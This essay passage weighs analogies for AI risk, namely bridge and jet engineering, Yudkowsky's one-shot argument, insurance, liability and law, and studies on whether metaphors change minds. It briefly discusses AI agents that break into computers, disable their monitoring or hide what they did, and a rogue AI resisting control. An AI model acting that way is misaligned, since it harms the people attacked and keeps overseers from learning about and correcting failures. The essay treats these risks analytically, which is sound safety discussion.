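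If AI developers behave like Petroski's engineers, a long series of harmless models would tempt them to cut back on testing, and the risk would grow with their confidence. But Petroski's account is also a problem for Russell's analogy. Many bridges had to fall before "building bridges" could come to mean building bridges that stay up. Russell describes a profession that has learned from a long history of deadly failures, and he wants AI developers to behave as if they had already learned from failures of their own.

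### The argument from jet engines

Unlike Hinton and Bengio, LeCun concludes from the history of engineering that AI will become safe in the normal way. In TIME's *Yann LeCun*, an interview from his years as Meta's chief AI scientist, he rejects the idea that somebody will switch on a superintelligent system, get it slightly wrong and lose control of the world. He compares this to flying the first transatlantic jet with a thousand passengers and no test flights, which he says nobody would be stupid enough to do.

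Jets became extremely safe through decades of careful engineering, he says, and few people besides the engineers could understand the details. People without much skill can imagine hundreds of ways for a jet engine to blow up, but only experts can design one that doesn't. TechSpot quotes a related remark, that worrying about the safety of human-level AI is like asking someone in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe, which nobody could have answered because the turbojet hadn't been invented.

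This is a good reply to anyone who argues that superintelligence can never be safe because nobody can yet explain how to make it so. It also explains why LeCun dismisses the hope of "solving" alignment in a few years, since engineers keep improving the safety of jets rather than solving it once and for all.

TIME's editors added a note that this trial and error had killed thousands of passengers. In 1954, for example, two Comets, the first type of jet airliner, broke up in flight within three months of each other, killing 56 people. Airlines stopped flying them. Investigators recovered wreckage from the sea, put another Comet in a tank of water and repeatedly raised and lowered its cabin pressure until the metal cracked from fatigue. Manufacturers everywhere learned from the result. It was a terrible way to learn, but it worked because the accidents left evidence and airlines could ground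 the aircraft while investigators studied it.

Besides refinement, LeCun relies on guardrails. He told TIME that he would hard-wire objectives into an AI system so that it couldn't produce an output that broke them. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* reports that in a later talk he still believed in safety by design, and compared the level of risk to that of aeroplanes. This is close to Russell's demand that safety be part of what developers mean by AI. But LeCun's proposal applies to a kind of system that the leading companies aren't building. He considers language models an "off-ramp" from the road to truly intelligent machines. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he says that a few conceptual breakthroughs are still missing and that AI will be a tool for scientists "for a long time". Language models now solve open problems in mathematics, which makes it harder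 to rule out that companies will reach superintelligence with them. If they do, those systems won't have his guardrails.

### Failures that people can't learn from

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that people make most technologies safe by trial and error, but they deny that this will work for superintelligence. In a passage that Barnett and his colleagues quote, they distinguish the time before an AI is powerful enough to kill everyone from the time after. Engineers can test their ideas only before that point, but the ideas have to work on the first try after it, because nobody would survive a failure.

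Barnett and his colleagues doubt there is a sharp line between before and after. They give Microsoft as an example of something in between, since nobody could easily shut it down, but it couldn't easily take over the world. They expect AI systems to spend time in that middle range, able to resist control in some circumstances but not others, while people observe the problems and correct them. Collier agrees that the argument about a single try depends on a sudden jump in ability. If progress is continuous, even if fairly fast, she thinks people will get more than one chance.

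Yudkowsky told Collier that his argument doesn't depend on a sudden jump. He explained why in May 2026 in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (Yudkowsky, 2026), with examples from space flight and war. One is Viking 1, a NASA lander on Mars. Its engineers couldn't repair it in person, so they had built it to accept new software by radio. In November 1982 they sent an update to protect its ageing battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and the lander could no longer receive anything, including a correction.

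Yudkowsky's other main example is the Maginot Line, the chain of forts that France built after the First World War. In 1940, German troops went round the strongest forts by coming through the Ardennes forest. France had learned a lot from the previous war, and the invasion was continuous, with one battalion following another. But France didn't have time to learn from the first battalion what was wrong with its defences and rebuild them before the next one arrived. Yudkowsky calls it a fallacy to infer from many small, recoverable failures that people can recover if the whole project fails.

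These examples show that gradual change doesn't guarantee a second chance, but not that AI will be like a lost spacecraft or a lost war. Yudkowsky chose projects that didn't allow a second try, just as LeCun and Barnett chose machines that allowed one.

The danger remains even if the first failure isn't fatal. Suppose that developers have to learn from 50 serious failures before AI is safe. If each has a 1% chance of being irreversible, they have about a 61% chance of getting through all 50. If each has a 10% chance, they have about a 0.5% chance. However, this calculation treats the failures as equally dangerous. LeCun's argument depends on mild failures usually coming first and teaching developers how to avoid the severe ones. In that case, most of the 50 would carry almost no risk of being irreversible.

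### What evidence would decide it

Lawfare's review of the book calls the central thesis unproven because three questions remain open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI could overthrow humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. Counting the failures people have survived won't answer these questions. People survived all the incidents of 2026 in which AI agents broke into other organisations' computers, but both sides expected people to survive failures by systems of this strength.

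How long AI systems stay in the middle range would be better evidence. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) cites the board game Go, where within a year AI went from never beating the weakest human professionals to never losing to the strongest. Collier points to language models, which have spent far longer between the abilities of a "village idiot" and of Einstein than Yudkowsky once predicted. That time matters relative to how long repairs take. If developers need a year to understand a serious fault and a much more capable system arrives every six months, they will always be repairing an outdated system.

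Researchers could also check whether repairs keep working as systems become more capable. Barnett and his colleagues say that OpenAI's models became dramatically easier to control between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because the company released them, noticed problems and fixed them. Collier adds that openly hostile outbursts, like those of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023, have become very rare, but she doubts that the same fixes will be enough for far more capable systems. GPT-6.1 Astra's alignment tests also showed that improvement isn't automatic. Researchers could run a stricter test by predicting how well a safeguard will work on the next, more capable model, then applying it unchanged. The case for learning by refinement would be much stronger if such predictions kept coming true across large jumps in ability, while Yudkowsky's case would be much stronger if they failed more often as the jumps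 grew.

The most worrying failures would be those that damage the ability to correct them, as the Viking update did. An agent that breaks into a company's computers does harm, but its developer can still switch it off. An agent that disables its monitoring or hides what it has done keeps people from learning from the mistake. A few incidents of hiding or disabled monitoring should therefore alarm people more than many break-ins that the developer can still stop.

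The damage from a failure also depends on who can resist it. Understanding AI argues that a rogue AI would start with far fewer resources than governments and large companies. They could also get help from other AI systems, since rival companies would probably have models nearly as capable within months. That would tend to keep a failure local, but less so if similar training had given the rival models the same fault. Engineers had time to strengthen the Bronx–Whitestone Bridge after the one at Tacoma fell, whereas a fault in an AI model is present in every copy at once.

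### Who can close a bridge?

The workers and engineers at Quebec had seen the steel bending, but nobody stopped the work. Knowing about a danger helps only if somebody has the authority to act on it, and bridge engineers now work among people who do. The client, usually a public body, makes the design code part of the contract and can refuse to open a bridge that doesn't meet it. Insurers can charge careless engineers more or refuse to cover them. If a bridge falls, courts can use the code to judge whether the engineer was negligent. AI developers in 2026 face weaker versions of all these checks.

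Large customers could demand evidence of safety before they buy access to a model, but most users can't check what a company tells them. A highway department also answers to the people who will drive across the bridge, while a business that uses AI may profit from a system whose failures would hurt somebody else.

Insurers have started to limit their cover for AI. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use standard wording to exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability policies. A business without cover has a reason to be careful, but an insurer that won't pay for any harm has no reason to inspect the system. And no insurer could pay out after a catastrophe on the scale that Yudkowsky and Soares fear.

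Courts have begun to hear claims about harm from chatbots. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to sue Character.AI under product liability law over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the case didn't establish what makes a chatbot defective. Without an accepted code, courts also find it harder to decide what a careful developer would have done. Lawsuits compensate people for harm that has already happened. The threat of a lawsuit can make a company more careful about accidents it could pay for, but it adds much less caution about an accident with damages far beyond what the company could pay, and none about one that would kill everyone who could sue.

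Legislators can act earlier. California's law on the most advanced AI, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it and report serious incidents. The state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. The European Union's AI Act goes further, requiring developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, and from August 2026 the European Commission can fine them up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the limit is €600 million.

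Both laws are binding, unlike the White House accord that six technology companies signed in September. But neither requires developers to get a regulator's approval before releasing a general-purpose model, and the California law mainly holds companies to plans they wrote themselves. Bridge builders would be in a similar position if they could choose how strong to make a bridge and were penalized only for departing from that choice.

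The European Commission can require a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market, which is the closest power to closing a bridge. That could work for a model that runs on the company's own computers, but it can't undo the release of a model whose weights the developer has published. Russell would therefore build some of the enforcement into the chips, since anyone can copy software but very few companies can make the hardware it needs.

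## Do these analogies change people's minds?

The sources consulted include no experiments on whether the alien message, the asteroid or the bridge changes people's minds, though one may exist. The closest evidence comes from experiments on metaphors for crime and a small poll about arguments for AI risk. It suggests that the analogies would have small effects and that listeners are poor judges of what influenced them.

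### Crime as a beast or a virus

The crime experiment that Maas cites was the first of five in Thibodeau and Boroditsky's *Metaphors We Think With* (2011). They gave 485 students a short report on rising crime in an invented city called Addison. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city, and half that it was a virus infecting the city. Both versions gave the same crime figures. The students then wrote what Addison should do, and two coders sorted the answers into enforcement, such as more police and prisons, and reform, such as better schools and less poverty.

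The psychologists had first asked 28 other people how to deal with a real beast or a real virus in a city. Those who imagined a beast wanted to catch it and kill or cage it, while those who imagined a virus wanted to find its source and stop it spreading. If readers reason from the metaphor, they should want to treat crime the same way.

The later experiments ran online and changed the report or the task. In the last two, participants chose which of four issues to investigate instead of proposing a solution.

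| Where the word appeared | Task | Chose enforcement after "beast" | Chose enforcement after "virus" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the report, with matching verbs | Propose a solution | 74% | 56% |
| First sentence only | Propose a solution | 71% | 54% |
| Separate vocabulary task before the report | Propose a solution | 64% | 65% |
| First sentence only | Choose what to investigate | 40% | 22% |
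| Last sentence only | Choose what to investigate | 31% | 36% |

A single word made a difference of 17 or 18 percentage points, but only if it described crime and came before the rest of the text. Participants who only gave a synonym for "beast" or "virus" before reading weren't affected, so the word alone doesn't explain the result. Thibodeau and Boroditsky think a metaphor shapes how people interpret what they read next. If that also holds for AI, a speaker who opens with the alien message analogy will influence an audience more than one who ends with it.

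Only 3% of the students in the first experiment said the metaphor had influenced them; most credited the crime statistics. In a 2013 follow-up, *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*, the metaphors affected even people who couldn't remember which one they had read. Asking an audience whether the alien story convinced them is therefore a poor way to find out.

These experiments had no neutral version, so they couldn't show whether the beast made people favour enforcement, the virus put them off it, or both. Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, added a version that simply called crime a problem. The one-word report also contained other phrases that could support either metaphor, such as "defense systems have weakened", so they replaced these in half of the texts. Participants ranked five measures against crime,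 and the researchers counted how many of each person's top two involved enforcement.

The metaphor made no difference to this count in any of their four experiments, one in the Netherlands and three in the United States. In the largest, with 1,026 people, the average was 1.05 for the beast, 1.09 for the virus and 1.10 for the plain problem. Reading about crime at all did matter. In the second experiment, the average rose from 0.75 before reading to 1.15 afterwards, whichever version people had read. The first three experiments had only about a 28% chance of detecting a small effect, so Steen and colleagues ran the large one.

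Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015) responded with two new experiments in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*. They found that public opinion on crime had shifted since their original studies, but that the metaphors still influenced people. The evidence suggests that a metaphor can sometimes change which policy people prefer, but the effect can't be relied on to be as large as 18 points.

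It is also unclear how much of this applies to AI. Russell and Harris tell a story, say openly that AI is like it, and draw conclusions, rather than inserting a single word into a report. The closest equivalent is the first experiment of the 2013 follow-up, in which people compared the two metaphors openly and could say which policies each one supported. This shows that they understood the metaphors, but it doesn't show that either one changed their views.

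The crime experiments described the same crime figures with two metaphors, beast and virus, which suggested different remedies. The AI analogies are worth testing for a similar effect. The asteroid may make people want a large technical project, while the bridge may make them want safety codes and inspectors, even if both leave them equally worried.

### What people compare AI to

Americans rarely choose frightening metaphors for AI when they come up with their own. For *From tools to thieves* (2025), Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues asked people between May 2023 and August 2024 for the best metaphor for how AI works, and collected 11,790 usable answers. They sorted most of these into 20 groups. Tools and brains were the most common, at 10% each, followed by search engines at 9%. Animals made up 2%. One person in that group compared AI to a tame wolf that is "really cool but has potential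 to be dangerous", which is close to Hinton's tiger cub. None of the 20 groups is about aliens, asteroids or bridges, which isn't surprising, because a question about how AI works gives people little reason to think about superintelligence.

The researchers also asked how much people trusted AI and how willing they were to use it. Age, gender, race, date and use of AI explained 12% of the variation in trust. The 20 groups of metaphors explained another 3%, and scores for how warm, competent and human-like each metaphor made AI sound explained a further 6%. People who called AI a thief trusted it less, while those who compared it to a god trusted it more, so comparing AI to a vastly superior being doesn't always go with alarm.

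Cheng and colleagues say that their data can't show cause and effect. Someone may call AI a thief because they already distrust it. Trust in today's chatbots also differs from concern about future systems, since a person can rely on a chatbot every day and still fear what its successors might do.

### Which arguments raise people's estimates

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* is the study closest to this question. It covers four informal polls of the American public in 2024, with about 570 participants, 500 of them in the main poll. Participants estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause humanity to go extinct or be substantially disempowered, read one argument, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and gave the estimate again.

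In the main poll, 65% of participants didn't change their estimate, 20% raised it and 15% lowered it. The average rose by about 1.3% (presumably percentage points) from 24%. Even this small shift may be due to chance. If everyone who changed their estimate had moved up or down at random, the gap between the two groups would be at least this large about 7% of the time.

One of the eleven texts was a control. It was introduced as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but its only claim was that AI might contribute a lot to music production. Participants rated it the third most compelling, but it was the third worst at raising their estimates. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 and then cut their estimate from 26% to zero. People may call an argument compelling because it is clear or interesting, or to be polite.

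The argument closest to the alien analogy is the "second species" argument. Grace and Young (2024) summarise it in *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*: humans dominate other animals because of their superior abilities, AI will in effect be a species with abilities superior to ours, and so AI will dominate humans. They illustrate it by asking whether orangutans should have felt safe inventing humans. Unlike Russell's message from space, this argument is a prediction about AI and doesn't include decades of notice.

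The second species argument did moderately well at raising estimates. Three others did better: that powerful people may pursue futures others would consider catastrophic, that AI may help people develop dangerous technologies, and that events may move too fast for anyone to control. All three are about familiar human problems growing out of control. This is weak evidence that audiences find such problems easier to believe in than a new kind of being. If AI Impacts divided the main poll evenly, only about 45 people read each argument, and the answers of two or three of them could change the ranking.

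The argument that developers don't understand how their systems work was among the least effective in the poll. It resembles the "grown, not crafted" objection to the bridge analogy, but respondents weren't shown the argument that AI companies should meet the standards of bridge engineers.

The argument from expert opinion did worst of all. This is a problem for Tegmark's asteroid analogy, which relies on what half of the astronomers believe. A reader of the AI Impacts report suggested that the text may have lowered people's estimates because it gave 5% as an example of what experts think, while the median participant had started at 11%. Participants who started above 5% had a good reason to lower their number.

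Anyone trying to persuade her that the danger is great would have failed, but she now knows something she didn't know before. *Persuading* people means moving them towards the speaker's view, whereas *informing* them means leaving them with more accurate beliefs. The poll measured only persuasion. Participants said whether they understood the argument, but the poll didn't test their understanding, and nobody knows the correct probability to compare their answers with.

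The polls also showed that an effect can easily reverse. In the first poll, each argument came with counterarguments, and 21 people lowered their estimates while seven raised them. Once Grace and Young removed the counterarguments, estimates went up overall. A speaker may therefore raise listeners' estimates, but listeners who later read the critics may end up lowering theirs.

### Analogies in expert debates

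Experts already know the standard arguments, so analogies may affect them differently. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used three language models to analyse what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about AI between 2018 and early 2026. The models divided each argument into facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and value judgements. Analogies were not a category, so the results don't show how often optimists and pessimists use them.

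The study does show what can happen to an analogy in a debate. It compares LeCun with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligence. LeCun cited the turbojet, which engineers made safe by refining it over decades. Yampolskiy compared permanent control to a perpetual motion machine, which is physically impossible. The models found seven conflicts between the two arguments and judged that only three were independent of the others. The conflict over analogies wasn't one of those three. According to this analysis, it would disappear if the two men agreed on whether AI will advance gradually enough for safety work to keep up.

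That judgement comes from language models working on summaries of the conversations, but it is plausible. Whether AI is more like a turbojet or a perpetual motion machine depends largely on how AI will develop, so two people who disagree about that will naturally choose different analogies.

In the whole debate about extinction, 40% of the independent disagreements were about causes and 26% about forecasts. Only 11% were about values, since both sides think extinction would be terrible. This limits how far the alien and asteroid analogies can persuade experts, because neither is evidence of how fast AI will improve or whether people could recover from a failure. Koçak and colleagues also cite an earlier project in which opposing experts spent months discussing AI risk, but their views moved only a little closer. A TED audience may be easier to persuade, because fewer people have already made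 up their minds.

### How to test the three analogies

A direct test would randomly assign people to one of seven texts: the three analogies, a plain statement of the claim behind each, and a text on an unrelated subject. The plain version of Russell's asteroid might read, "Superintelligence could arrive in 50 years, and making it safe could take longer, so work should start now." Comparing the two versions would separate the effect of the analogy from the effect of hearing about the danger at all, which was what moved Steen's readers.

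The researchers would need to measure three things:

- *Concern*: how likely people think a catastrophe is, and how much they would give up to prevent one.
- *Understanding*: whether they can say what the argument claims, and whether they have picked up anything it doesn't claim.
- *Policy*: what they think governments and companies should do, first in their own words and then from a list.

The questions about understanding would test Barnett's complaint that analogies leave listeners with false impressions. Researchers could ask readers of the alien message whether the text said that AI will be hostile, and whether people could still decide not to build it. They could ask readers of the asteroid text whether scientists know when superintelligence will arrive, and readers of the bridge text whether anyone can calculate how likely an AI system is to fail. The asteroid text could make people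 more worried than the plain text does while also misleading many of them into thinking that scientists know the date.

Half of each group should also read the best objection to their text, since AI Impacts got such different results with counterarguments. Everyone should answer again a month later, because an effect that disappears by then would do little for someone who wants decades of preparation.

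The sample would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference like the one between 74% and 56% in the first crime experiment, researchers need about 110 people per group. To detect a rise from 50% to 55%, they need about 1,600 per group. With seven groups, the total is roughly 11,000, or twice that if they want equally precise results for people who read an objection and people who didn't. Cheng and colleagues recruited nearly 13,000 people, so a test on this scale is feasible.
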